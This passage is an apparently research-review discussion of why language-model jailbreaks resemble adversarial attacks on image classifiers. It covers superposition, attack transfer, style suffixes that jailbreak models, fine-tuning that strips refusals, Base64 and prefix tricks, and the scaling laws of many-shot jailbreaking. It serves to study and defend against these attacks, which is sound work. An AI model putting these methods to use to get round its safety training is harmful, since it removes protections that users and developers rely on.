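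They divided each accuracy by what the same training method achieved with the original images, and took the lowest of the four ratios. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio was 0.791 for robust features but only 0.307 for non-robust ones. In the original experiments, which used only training with labels, the two scores were almost the same, at 0.854 and 0.823.

Attacks followed the same pattern. Adversarial images made against one network trained with labels also fooled others trained that way, even with different architectures, but transferred poorly to networks trained by other methods, even with the same architecture. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method.

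They also question the experiment that removed non-robust features. With perturbations of up to 4/255, one classifier trained on the rebuilt images was right 14.35% of the time under projected gradient descent and 12.37% under a stronger attack. Removing features from the data therefore gave limited robustness, which suggests that the data are not the only source of the vulnerability.

This objection is hard to apply to language models because their pre-training resembles both sides of the comparison. Predicting the next token is formally classification with a label, but it is also a generative task, like filling in a missing patch. Li and colleagues found that non-robust features taken from the three methods without labels did not carry over to other methods either. Each training method may therefore produce its own brittle patterns. Language models and image classifiers could then both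 be vulnerable because they rely on such patterns, even if the patterns had little in common.

### Storing more features than there is room for

Another explanation concerns how a network stores features rather than which ones it learns. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A layer with two dimensions has room for only two directions at right angles. If it represents seven features, some of their directions must overlap, so reading one feature also picks up part of the others.

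In the simplest model, the layer's activation $h$ is a sum of feature directions $v_i$, each multiplied by the strength $a_i$ of that feature. If every direction has length 1, reading feature $j$ gives:

$$v_j\cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

The sum on the right is interference, which is usually small because most features are absent from any given input. Two features can share a single dimension by pointing in opposite directions, and Shi and colleagues note that a suitable non-linear readout recovers both almost perfectly if they are rarely present. But an attacker can choose a combination of features that would almost never occur in natural data.

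*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with seven classes in two dimensions. In a simplified version, the seven directions are evenly spaced around a circle, about 51 degrees apart. The overlap $v_j\cdot v_i$ is 0.62 for neighbouring classes, −0.22 for classes two steps apart and −0.90 for classes three steps apart. The network should name the class with the most evidence.

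Suppose an input contains evidence of 1 for class 1 and none for the others. Class 1 scores 1, its neighbour class 2 scores 0.62, and the network correctly answers "class 1". The attacker now adds evidence of 0.3 for class 3 and 0.3 for class 4:

- Class 1 scores 1 − 0.3 × 0.22 − 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.66.
- Class 2 scores 0.62 + 0.3 × 0.62 − 0.3 × 0.22 = 0.74.

Class 2 now has the highest score of all seven, although the input contains no evidence for it. Class 1 still has more than three times as much evidence as any other class. With seven dimensions instead of two, the directions could all be at right angles to each other. Each class's score would then equal its evidence, and this attack would fail.

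Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks on tasks of this kind and attacked them with projected gradient descent. The attacks closely matched those predicted from the overlaps, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the connection between superposition and vulnerability to attack in both directions. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. When they made the features rarer, the networks packed more of them into each dimension and generally became easier to attack. When they used adversarial training to make the networks more robust, superposition decreased. The average overlap between features was about twice as high in the non-robust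 networks as in the robust ones.

An exception was that vulnerability dropped when the networks arranged their features in opposite pairs, so it depends on more than the amount of superposition. Two networks can represent the same number of features but differ in which ones interfere with each other.

### From toy networks to real ones

Evidence from realistic networks is less direct. Gorton and Lewis could not directly change the amount of superposition in ResNet18, an image classifier, so they could test only whether robustness affects superposition. They also had to measure superposition indirectly, using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of features. The autoencoder worked better on more robust versions of ResNet18, as we would expect if they had less superposition. Adversarial images made with projected gradient descent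 activated 2.8 times as many features as ordinary images in the last group of layers.

Stevinson and colleagues used larger image classifiers and narrowed the layer just before the output. With only two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the overlaps predicted much of an attack's effect on the other classes' scores (correlation 0.89). With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. The narrow layer reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 89.3% to 58.7%, so it isn't typical of a well-designed classifier.

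Some networks may effectively narrow their layers during training, even without an explicit constraint. Weight decay, a standard training technique that discourages large weights, reduced the number of dimensions one classifier effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to create adversarial vulnerability but not necessary for it.

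Superposition and non-robust features could both be part of the explanation. Gorton and Lewis suggest that training on mislabelled images works because the attacks contain interfering combinations of individually useful features. Stevinson and colleagues argue that whether a feature is brittle depends partly on how the network stores it, so the same feature could be robust in a network that gives it a separate direction but fragile in one where it overlaps with others.

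Both sets of attack experiments used only toy networks and image classifiers. Language models also meet the basic condition for superposition. Stevinson and colleagues point out that Llama 3 8B computes scores for more than 128,000 tokens from 4,096 numbers, so the tokens' directions cannot all be at right angles. This shows that interference is possible, but it doesn't show that jailbreaks exploit it.

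### Harmless patterns that work as jailbreaks

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Unseen*, looked in language models for a counterpart to non-robust features. They had a model answer 1,000 harmless requests in a particular style, with one set of replies in verse and another in a point-by-point structure. Using only these harmless examples, they then optimised a suffix for each set to make a model answer any request in that style.

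They added the finished suffixes to other harmless requests to check that the suffixes had captured the style. They also added them to 520 harmful requests. The table shows the results for suffixes made of real tokens.

| Suffix | Llama 2: replies in the style | Llama 2: successful jailbreaks | Mistral 7B: replies in the style | Mistral 7B: successful jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem | 88.4% | 0.0% | 77.0% | 66.8% |
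| Point-by-point structure | 87.0% | 67.8% | 88.4% | 88.3% |

A suffix trained only to produce lists jailbroke Llama 2 about two-thirds of the time. A suffix trained to produce poems controlled the style of Llama 2's replies equally well but never jailbroke it, so a feature can strongly influence a model without weakening its refusals.

Zhao and colleagues traced this difference to the model's final internal state just before it replies. They used suffixes made of continuous vectors. Structured suffixes jailbroke Llama 2 99.4% of the time, and poem suffixes 3.8%. With the structured suffix, the model's state correlated more with the state for the suffix alone (0.78) than with the state for the request alone (0.47). With the poem suffix, the request had more influence (0.95, compared with 0.54 for the suffix).

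The shallow safety training described in the previous section might also help explain the difference. A model can easily refuse in verse, but a refusal rarely begins as a numbered list of steps, so a suffix that forces a list may make the model skip the opening tokens where it would normally refuse. Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, optimising suffixes on harmful requests and answers and then adding them to harmless requests. Some of these suffixes gave the replies a recognisable style. One made them repetitive, and another made them look like programs in BASIC, an old programming language. Each produced its style in more than half of the harmless replies and jailbroke the model about 90% of the time. Other suffixes produced no style that the researchers could identify.

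### How close is the parallel with images?

Both sets of experiments connect attacks to patterns that also have ordinary uses. Ilyas and colleagues showed that adversarial changes contain information that helps classify normal photographs, and Zhao and colleagues showed that a pattern learned from harmless text can act as an attack.

However, the image features are brittle and invisible to people, while a numbered list is easy to see. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only features people can recognise and that language models may have non-robust ones too. Their results therefore support the idea that adversarial suffixes can contain meaningful features, but are not evidence that language models depend on the same kind of feature as image classifiers.

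Their fine-tuning experiment comes closest to training a classifier on mislabelled images. They added the BASIC suffix to harmless requests, collected the replies and removed anything harmful. They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on this data and sent it harmful requests without any suffix. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 99.2%. In both experiments, data produced with an attack on one model changed how another model treated unaltered inputs.

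But the new image classifier had learned to recognise ordinary photographs, which is a useful skill, whereas GPT-4o had lost a safeguard. GPT-4o also gave harmful answers to 72.7% of requests after fine-tuning on the point-by-point replies, which did not come from an attack. The rate was 4.9% after fine-tuning on poems and 0.5% after a random sample of harmless data. Some harmless styles evidently interfere with refusal much more than others, whether a suffix or training introduces them.

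### Why attacks carry over from one model to another

If two models have learned similar features, an attack that exploits those features in one should also work on the other. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five kinds of network on mislabelled images made with a single classifier. The classifier's adversarial examples most often fooled normally trained networks of the kinds that had learned most from these images.

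Stevinson and colleagues controlled how similarly their small networks arranged features by changing how the input features were related. When the features were unrelated, networks that started from different random weights arranged them differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the features tended to appear in pairs, 33% transferred. When all the features were linked in a fixed circular order, the networks arranged them almost identically, and 98% transferred.

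Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer a more general theory. They distinguish attacks on a model's input from attacks that directly change its internal activations, and argue that only input attacks should normally transfer. Their proof uses two networks that give the same output for every input but represent the input differently. The first network computes an internal representation $\phi(x)$, a list of $H$ numbers, and takes a weighted sum of it:

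$$f(x) = w\cdot\phi(x)$$

The second transforms the representation with an invertible matrix $Q$ and adjusts its weights to compensate:

$$\tilde f(x) = (Q^{\top}w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w\cdot\phi(x)$$

Both networks compute the same function, so any change to the input has the same effect on their outputs. If the attacker instead adds a vector $\delta$ to each network's internal representation, the first network's output changes by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second's by $w\cdot(Q\delta)$. These changes generally differ, because a direction that has a large effect in one network may represent something else in the other.

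To see how different they are, let $Q$ be a rotation. The most effective attack of a given size on the first network points along $w$. The effect on the second network, as a fraction of the effect on the first, is:

$$R = \frac{w\cdot(Qw)}{\|w\|^2} = \cos\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and its rotated version. At 60 degrees, the attack keeps half its effect. At 90 degrees it has no effect, and at 180 degrees it moves the output in the opposite direction from the one the attacker wanted.

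In a space with many dimensions, a random rotation almost always leaves $w$ nearly at right angles to where it started. The average of $R$ is zero, because the attack is as likely to help the second network as to harm it. Ignoring the sign, its average size is approximately:

$$\mathbb{E}|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

With 4,096 dimensions, this is $\sqrt{2/(3.1416 \times 4096)}$, or about 1.2%. Gupta and colleagues also give an upper limit on the probability of a larger effect. By their formula, the chance that the attack keeps at least 10% of its strength in either direction is less than one in 300 million.

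The result for input attacks is true almost by definition, since two networks with identical outputs must make identical mistakes. Separately trained networks don't compute exactly the same function, so the proof doesn't explain why they often agree on adversarial inputs. Shared features or similar patterns of interference could explain this agreement. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than random rotations.

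### Testing the theory on three kinds of model

Gupta and colleagues first trained ten copies of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. Attacks on the pixels lost little or no effectiveness when applied to copies they weren't made for. Attacks on the internal layers worked on the copies they were made for but mostly failed on the others. Attacks on the first layer tested did transfer occasionally, perhaps because the copies had not yet diverged much by that layer.

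The language-model experiments used soft prompts, which are lists of continuous vectors fed to the model in place of tokens. Researchers optimised 80 such vectors to make a model answer harmful requests, then tested them on other models of the same width. They rarely worked there, whereas suffixes made of real tokens had transferred from open models to several commercial ones in 2023. But the soft prompts also varied greatly in strength between runs, which limits what this comparison can show.

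In a second test, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved versions during training, which gave them 13 closely related models. The average cosine similarity between these models' internal representations was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for models that different developers had trained. Soft prompts now transferred consistently, as the theory predicts for models whose representations are aligned.

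The third test used models that accept both images and text. Gupta and colleagues optimised text suffixes against two of these models at a time and tried them on 14 others. A single suffix could succeed 100% of the time on one model and never on another. Transfer seemed stronger between models built on the same family of language model, while the vision component made little difference. Attacks on the input can therefore transfer, but they do not always do so.

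### Image jailbreaks that don't transfer

The theory was partly meant to explain a surprising earlier result. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 40 open models that accept images. Optimising an image against a single model always produced a jailbreak for that model in fewer than 500 steps. The images had almost no effect on any other model, even one with the same vision component or the same language model.

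Attacking eight models at once produced an image that jailbroke all eight, in about as many steps as attacking one, but the image failed on every model outside the group. This differs from the usual result with image classifiers, where attacking several models together can improve transfer.

Transfer appeared only between models that were nearly the same. In one test, the models had identical starting weights and some had extra training data. An image made for one model raised the others' harmfulness scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. Training a single model further also weakened the attack. But when Schaeffer and colleagues made an image to attack eight models very similar to a target model, it worked almost as well on the target as a direct attack.

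They suggest that an image gives the attacker too much freedom. A 20-token suffix has at most about $10^{104}$ possible values, while one of their images has about $10^{1{,}900{,}000}$. With so many options, the search may find an image that exploits only peculiarities of the attacked models. This can't be the whole explanation, because attacks on image classifiers also have a great deal of freedom and often transfer. Even a budget of 8/255 allows about $10^{3{,}780}$ ways to alter a CIFAR-10 image.

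Gupta and colleagues instead treat the image as an attack on the model's internal representation. In the models they studied, a network called a connector converts the picture into vectors for the language model, and each model's connector does this differently. When they skipped the connector and optimised the vectors directly, the attacks did transfer, which supports their view that the connector blocks transfer.

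However, calling an image an internal attack is awkward, because the same pixels count as input for a classifier. The image is part of the whole system's input, so it would affect two such systems equally if they computed the same function. The failures to transfer therefore show that these systems respond differently to adversarial images, possibly because of the connector. Without an independent rule for what counts as input, someone applying the theory could classify an attack as internal just because it failed to transfer.

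### Which suffixes transfer between language models

Ball and colleagues studied how attacks transfer between models and between requests. Within a single model, how strongly a suffix pushed the model away from refusal helped predict whether it succeeded, while similarity between requests mattered little.

Differences between individual requests and suffixes mattered much more, and a statistical model that accounted for them explained 61% to 79% of the variation in success. Some requests were vulnerable to many suffixes, and some suffixes worked on many requests. A suffix could fail on the request it was made for but succeed on others, which would be surprising if each suffix exploited the meaning of its original request.

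Suffixes made for Llama 3.2, which was harder to jailbreak, transferred better to Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's suffixes did to Llama. This may be because a suffix strong enough to overcome Llama's refusals is more than strong enough to overcome Qwen's. That would explain why transfer worked better in one direction, but not why two separately trained models respond to the same gibberish at all.

Non-robust features could be the missing explanation. Both models might have learned from similar internet text that certain odd token sequences go with particular kinds of reply. Ball and colleagues measured how the suffixes changed each model's activations, but did not trace those changes back to patterns in the training data.

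### Does transfer point to a shared cause?

Attacks transfer between image classifiers and also between language models, but this doesn't show that both are vulnerable for the same reason. Transfer shows that two systems respond to an attack in similar ways, but not why the response is wrong. The proof by Gupta and colleagues doesn't depend on how the two networks came to compute the same function. For example, the image-scaling attack described earlier worked on several products because of how their software shrank pictures, not because of anything the models had learned.

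Evidence that attacks transfer within each kind of model doesn't show that they transfer between the two kinds. Gupta and colleagues tested pixel changes on classifiers and token suffixes on language models, so their results don't show that the same feature makes both vulnerable. Chen and colleagues came closer to showing transfer between the two kinds when they trained an attack against Llama Guard and then used it on chatbots. But Llama Guard is itself a language model used as a classifier, and the attack was much less successful on most of the chatbots than on the BERT classifiers.

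Experiments that change the suspected cause are better evidence, but the ones described here are mostly about images. Robustness improved when researchers removed non-robust features from training images, and transfer rose from 5% to 98% when researchers changed how small networks arrange their features. The closest result for language models is that soft prompts transfer between fine-tuned versions of the same model, but those versions have so much in common that it's difficult to say which similarity causes the transfer.

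The point-by-point suffix could be used in a more informative test on language models. Developers could train several models on refusals in many formats, including numbered lists, and matching models on ordinary refusals. If the suffix works by exploiting a learned association between lists and compliance, it should be weaker on all the models in the first group than on their matches, including models it was not made for. If it still transferred just as well, the association would probably not be the cause.

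## Which attacks work through meaning and context, and do classifiers face anything like them?

Many jailbreaks are ordinary, readable text, such as a role-play or a long list of examples. Brittle features may explain why gibberish suffixes work, but they are less obviously relevant to readable jailbreaks, because the model often answers exactly what the user asked. Classifiers have long faced attackers who rewrite a whole input, but classifiers mostly lack the weaknesses that come from following instructions and learning from context.

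### Two gaps in safety training

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and an attacker can make these goals conflict. Suppose a restaurant trains its assistant never to reveal a sauce recipe. A customer asks for the recipe and tells the assistant to begin its reply with a specific cheerful sentence. The assistant writes the sentence because training penalised it for ignoring harmless instructions. Refusals rarely follow such an opening in its pre-training data, so it may then give the recipe.

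The second reason is mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can have abilities that its safety training didn't cover. If the restaurant used only English examples to teach the assistant to protect the recipe, the assistant may still answer a request written in Morse code, which it learned to read in pre-training.

In both cases the assistant gives the right recipe, which it could hardly do without understanding the request. Wei and colleagues therefore say that jailbreaks bring out unsafe capabilities rather than cause errors. However, a model can understand a request well enough to answer it while the part that controls refusal fails to classify it as harmful. Mismatched generalisation could therefore be an evasion attack on a classifier inside the model. Competing objectives are harder to describe this way, and they have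 no counterpart in an ordinary image classifier, which takes no instructions that could conflict with its task.

Wei and colleagues tested about 30 ways of presenting 32 harmful requests to GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, both from 2023. Without any attack, GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests and Claude none. Telling GPT-4 to start its reply with an agreeable phrase raised its rate to 22%, but telling it to start with a neutral greeting raised it to only 6%. Forbidding the usual wording of a refusal raised the rate to 25%, while reversing those rules lowered it to 0%. This suggests that the content of the instructions mattered, as we would expect from the competing-objectives account.

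Some of the evidence for mismatched generalisation comes from comparing GPT-4 with a weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the researchers encoded requests in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, GPT-4 answered 34% of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3%, and 91% of its replies were unclear, apparently because it could not read the encoding. GPT-4's ability to read Base64 gave it a weakness that GPT-3.5 Turbo lacked.

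Combining several techniques worked best, succeeding up to 94% of the time on GPT-4 and 84% on Claude. For every request, at least one method worked on each model. Claude refused every role-play attack, probably because Anthropic had trained it to, and even refused a harmless request presented as role-play. This training did not protect it against the other techniques. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) hypothesizes that a model may resist several techniques separately and still fail when an attacker combines them, because its safety training did not cover the combination.

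Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger will not solve either problem. More data does not guarantee that safety training will generalise as widely as the model's abilities. The conflict between objectives is built into the usual form of reinforcement learning, which rewards good replies but penalises the model for moving too far from its earlier version. They acknowledge that their evidence is indirect, because they could not inspect the training of GPT-4 or Claude. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two explanations a "prominent hypothesis" and said that researchers did not understand well enough why safeguards fail.

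### Attacks on circuitry and attacks on generalisation

Pfau's *A frame for thinking about adversarial attacks vs jailbreaks* divides attacks differently, into cognition attacks and generalisation attacks. Cognition attacks, such as GCG suffixes, exploit a particular model's internal circuitry. A capable model contains many useful circuits, and an attacker with enough control over the input can combine them to produce bad behaviour. Generalisation attacks exploit situations where training did not settle what the model should do. For instance, ordinary examples of refusals may not determine how a model should respond when a user asks for dangerous instructions and says that someone will kill them unless the model complies.

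This split helps compare language models with classifiers. The interference between features described in the previous section is a good example of useful structures combining badly, and researchers demonstrated it in image classifiers. The generalisation attacks Pfau describes raise a question about what the model should do. Developers of image classifiers rarely face that question, because they already know that a picture of a panda should get the label "panda".

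Pfau expects different defences to work against the two kinds of attack. More training data and exploration should steadily reduce generalisation failures, but their effect on cognition attacks is less clear. Rewording or filtering the input should help against many cognition attacks but do little against generalisation attacks, because a reworded threat still describes the same situation.

These categories are hard to apply. Pfau counts Base64 requests as cognition attacks, while Wei and colleagues use them as their main example of mismatched generalisation. One way to test between the two accounts would be to train a model to refuse harmful requests in many encodings, then try an encoding that it can read but that was left out of the refusal training. If the model refused, the original failure was probably a gap in the training data. If it still complied, more examples of the same kind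 would not be enough. Decoding the request before the model sees it would be a weaker test, because it should help under either account.

### Learning from the attacker's examples

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, an ability called in-context learning. If a prompt lists several English words, each followed by its French translation, the model will usually translate the next word. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that uses in-context learning to get around safety training. The attacker fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then puts the real request at the end. The model tends to continue the pattern and answer it.

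The attack needs a long prompt. It became practical when the longest context a model could accept grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million over the course of 2023. Five examples had no effect on Anthropic's Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. Anil and colleagues found that the probability of success followed a simple formula, called a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P] = C\,n^{-r} + K$$

$P$ is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful reply, and $n$ is the number of examples. $C$ is the model's initial resistance, $r$ is how fast it learns from the examples, and $K$ is a limit that more examples cannot overcome. The table uses the invented values $C = 8$, $r = 0.5$ and $K = 0$, and assumes that every request behaves the same way.

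| Examples in the prompt | $-\log P$ | Probability of the harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 16 | 2 | 13.5% |
| 64 | 1 | 36.8% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 60.7% |

A developer who tested this model with one or four examples might conclude that it was nearly safe, but failures follow the same curve and become frequent at 256 examples.

Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from the examples, so $r$ was higher and the attacker needed fewer of them. If $r$ were 0.75 in the table, the model would reach 36.8% after 16 examples instead of 64. Safety training mostly changed $C$. Doubling $C$ to 16 would raise the number of examples needed for the same probability from 64 to 256, which delays the attack without preventing it. Even when Anil and colleagues trained models on harmless responses to this attack, $r$ hardly changed.

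They also found power laws on harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions. This is some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking is a by-product of ordinary in-context learning, although two processes can follow similar curves for different reasons. If the same circuits produce both, it could be difficult to remove the vulnerability without making the model worse at learning from useful examples.

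The attack also doesn't need examples on the same topic as the request. When the final request was for deceptive content, examples only about discrimination did not work, but examples from many other harmful topics worked about as well as examples of deception. The model seems to learn something general about how the assistant in the prompt behaves.

All these results come from models released in 2023. Some defences worked much better than training. In one test with 205 examples, adding a written warning before and after the prompt cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Anil and colleagues did not measure whether the warnings made the model less useful.

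An image classifier normally labels each picture separately, so showing it hundreds of wrongly labelled pictures doesn't change how it labels the next one. The closest classifier attack to many-shot jailbreaking is poisoning, such as adding mislabelled emails to a spam filter's training data. Many-shot jailbreaking has a similar effect within a single prompt, but it doesn't change the model's weights, so the effect ends with the conversation.

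### A rare bad component and a common good one

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a statistical account of how a prompt can override training. They treat the model as a mixture of two components, each of which assigns a probability to any text $s$. The badly behaved component $P_-$ is rare and has a weight of $\alpha$, and the well-behaved component $P_+$ makes up the rest:

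$$P(s) = \alpha P_-(s) + (1-\alpha) P_+(s)$$

The components could correspond to different sources of training text, such as abusive forums and polite reference works. A prompt acts as evidence about which component the text comes from. After the prompt $s$, the odds are:

$$\frac{P(\text{bad}\mid s)}{P(\text{good}\mid s)} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.001, so the odds of the bad component start at 1 to 999. The attacker adds pieces of text that are each three times as likely under the bad component. Seven pieces multiply the odds by $3^7 = 2{,}187$, to 2,187/999, or about 2.19. The probability of the bad component is then 2.19/3.19, or about 0.69, up from 0.42 after six pieces. After ten pieces, it is 0.98.

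Making the bad component rarer helps less than we might expect. If $\alpha$ were one in a million, a thousand times smaller, the attacker would need 13 pieces instead of 7 to pass 50%. Each piece multiplies the odds, so the attack's length grows only with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$.

Wolf and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and assume that the bad component's average score is at most some negative number $\gamma$. A prompt then exists that brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$, and its length in sentences is:

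$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

$\beta$ is the minimum average evidence per sentence. If every sentence is three times as likely under the bad component as under the good one, $\beta$ is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. With $\alpha = 0.001$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives 9.6, so ten sentences are enough. If the developer generates 100 replies and shows the user only the best one, the attacker needs about four more sentences. A long safety prompt from the developer gives more protection because the attack has to grow in proportion to it. The model's own refusals also count as evidence for the good component, so an attack spread over a conversation needs more text in total.

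### What the mixture account assumes

Any model can be written as a mixture, but the theorem also makes the stronger assumptions that the bad component behaves badly after every prompt and that each new sentence continues to distinguish it from the good one. The weight $\alpha$ must also be above zero, so the theorem does not apply to a model whose training has removed the bad behaviour entirely.

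The proof constructs its prompt by sampling text from the bad component, which an attacker cannot extract from a real model. Wolf and colleagues instead sampled text from a version of Llama 2 13B that they had fine-tuned to behave badly. This text made the original chat model misbehave after a few sentences, close to the length they estimated from the theory. They also found that $\beta$ was about five times higher for the chat model than for a version with only pre-training. They conjecture that safety training may therefore make bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out with a prompt.

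They acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the next sentence and that real behaviour is harder to score than the theory assumes. Another objection is that the formula treats the attacker's text as evidence about how the model will behave. A model that had learned to separate what a user writes from what it should write would not have to update this way.

The simplest version of the theory also does not match the curves that Anil and colleagues measured. In the example with $\alpha = 0.001$, the negative logarithm of the bad component's probability falls from 6.9 to 0.38 after seven pieces, and each further piece cuts it to about a third. Under the power law in the table, halving the corresponding quantity always takes four times as many examples. Wolf and colleagues also consider evidence that weakens as the prompt gets longer, which might fit better. The mixture model therefore plausibly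 explains why context matters, but its assumption that each piece adds the same amount of evidence is probably wrong for many-shot jailbreaking.

Some classifiers use the same arithmetic. A simple spam filter, for example, starts with the odds that a message is spam and multiplies them by a factor for each word. If a spammer adds seven words that are each three times likelier in ordinary email, this divides the odds by 2,187, and the filter misclassifies the message. In Wolf and colleagues' account, the language model instead infers what kind of text it should write next, and its behaviour changes to match.

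### Limiting the attacker by the output

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, also try to prove that jailbreaks are unavoidable, but without dividing the model into two components. Any change to a prompt is noticeable, so they could not limit the attacker to imperceptible changes, as is common for attacks on images. They split each prompt into a concept, such as making a cake, and a query, which is how the user asks about it. The attacker can rewrite the query but must keep the concept.

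They then limit how far the rewriting can move the model's probabilities for its possible replies. The model counts as jailbroken if its harmful replies have a total probability of at least $p$. If $p$ is 0.01, an attacker at that threshold would need 100 attempts on average to get one harmful reply. The attacker can find a jailbreak with a probability of at least:

$$1 - \gamma_s\big(1 - \Phi(a + \sqrt{n-1}\,\epsilon)\big)$$

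Here $\epsilon$ is the distance the attacker can move the output, $n$ is the number of possible replies, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. The number $a$ is larger when more of the possible replies are harmful. The factor $\gamma_s$ (unrelated to the $\gamma$ above) is large if training has concentrated the model in a very safe region, out of the attacker's reach.

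The attacker's allowance is multiplied by $\sqrt{n-1}$, which resembles the $\sqrt{n}$ advantage over random noise in the linear model. This is partly because Su and colleagues based their proof on earlier work about the geometry of adversarial examples. But $n$ is the number of possible replies in their proof and the number of pixel values in the linear model, so the resemblance does not show that the two weaknesses have the same cause.

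The result depends heavily on its assumptions. If $\gamma_s$ is large enough, the formula gives a negative number and guarantees nothing. Su and colleagues also assume that safety training makes harmful replies less likely without eliminating them, and they study single exchanges rather than conversations. They argue that the usual penalty for moving away from the earlier model preserves these harmful replies, which resembles Wei and colleagues' complaint about competing objectives. When they changed the penalty for harmful requests, the average attack success rate across 11 kinds of test on HarmBench fell from 42.0% to 37.0%. The drop supports their argument, but most of the attacks that had succeeded still worked.

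### Why image attacks have a budget

As the first section explained, image attacks have a budget because the original image determines the correct label. More precisely, if $f$ is the classifier and $y(x')$ is the correct label of the altered image $x'$, the attack succeeds when:

$$f(x') \neq y(x')$$

Nobody has labelled the perturbed image $x'$, but if the perturbation budget is small, the original label still applies. An automatic search such as projected gradient descent can therefore run without a person checking each image.

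For a language model, suppose that $F$ is the set of outputs that the developer has forbidden. A jailbreak succeeds when:

$$f(x') \in F$$

The correct answer to $x'$ does not appear in this condition, so there is no reason to keep $x'$ close to any other input.

This contrast is clearest for outputs such as detailed instructions for making a weapon. In other cases, whether an output is wrong depends on the input. Rando and colleagues point out that getting a model to repeat harmful text that the user supplied reveals no meaningful vulnerability. Su and colleagues note that cultural and legal norms affect what counts as harmful. When attackers hide instructions in documents, the same action can be right or wrong depending on who asked for it.

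### Attackers on classifiers never had to stay within it

The small budget was useful for research, but real attackers of classifiers had no reason to stay within it. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for realistic attacks under five different constraints.

| What the attacker must do | Example |
|---|---|
| Change a given input so slightly that no one can tell | No compelling example found |
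| Preserve the content of a given input | Cropping a pirated boxing broadcast to avoid copyright detection |
| Produce an input that does not look suspicious | Wearing a disguise to get past a camera and a guard |
| Produce an input that carries certain content | Spam that still advertises, or malware that still runs |
| Produce any input at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

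More than fifty papers on defences had nevertheless assumed that the attacker starts from a random example and makes a small change. Gilmer and colleagues observe that someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign could knock it over. They also argue that the limit on the size of the change is a poor measure of what people notice, since shifting a whole photograph by one pixel is barely visible but often exceeds the limit.

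The spam that Dalvi and colleagues studied in 2004 could contain plainly visible innocent words, but it still had to deliver the advertisement. A jailbreak has a similar limit, because however the attacker phrases it, it must still obtain the information the attacker wants. In their theory, Su and colleagues apply this limit to prompts by requiring that the concept stay the same.

Classifiers and language models therefore both face unlimited attacks, which did not begin with language models, but this is weak evidence of a shared cause. Gilmer and colleagues note that people can also deceive hand-written programs and human judges, neither of which is fitted to data.

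*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which image classifiers would have to distinguish birds from bicycles. Attackers would have full access to each classifier and could submit any image, with no limit on how far it differed from an existing one. An attack would succeed if every human judge agreed that the image clearly showed one of the two and the classifier confidently chose the other. The first classifier to go 90 days without a successful attack would win the main prize.

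*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) says that no one had thoroughly studied unrestricted attacks on image classifiers, even though large, visible changes posed more of a threat in practice. Rando and colleagues likewise say that the vast majority of work on classifiers kept to small perturbations. Part of the contrast between bounded image attacks and unbounded jailbreaks therefore comes from what researchers chose to study.

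Even without a perturbation budget, the two kinds of attack are judged differently. Under the contest rules, judges of bird-or-bicycle entries have to look at the input, because only the image determines which answer is wrong, whereas judges of a jailbreak mainly look at the output.

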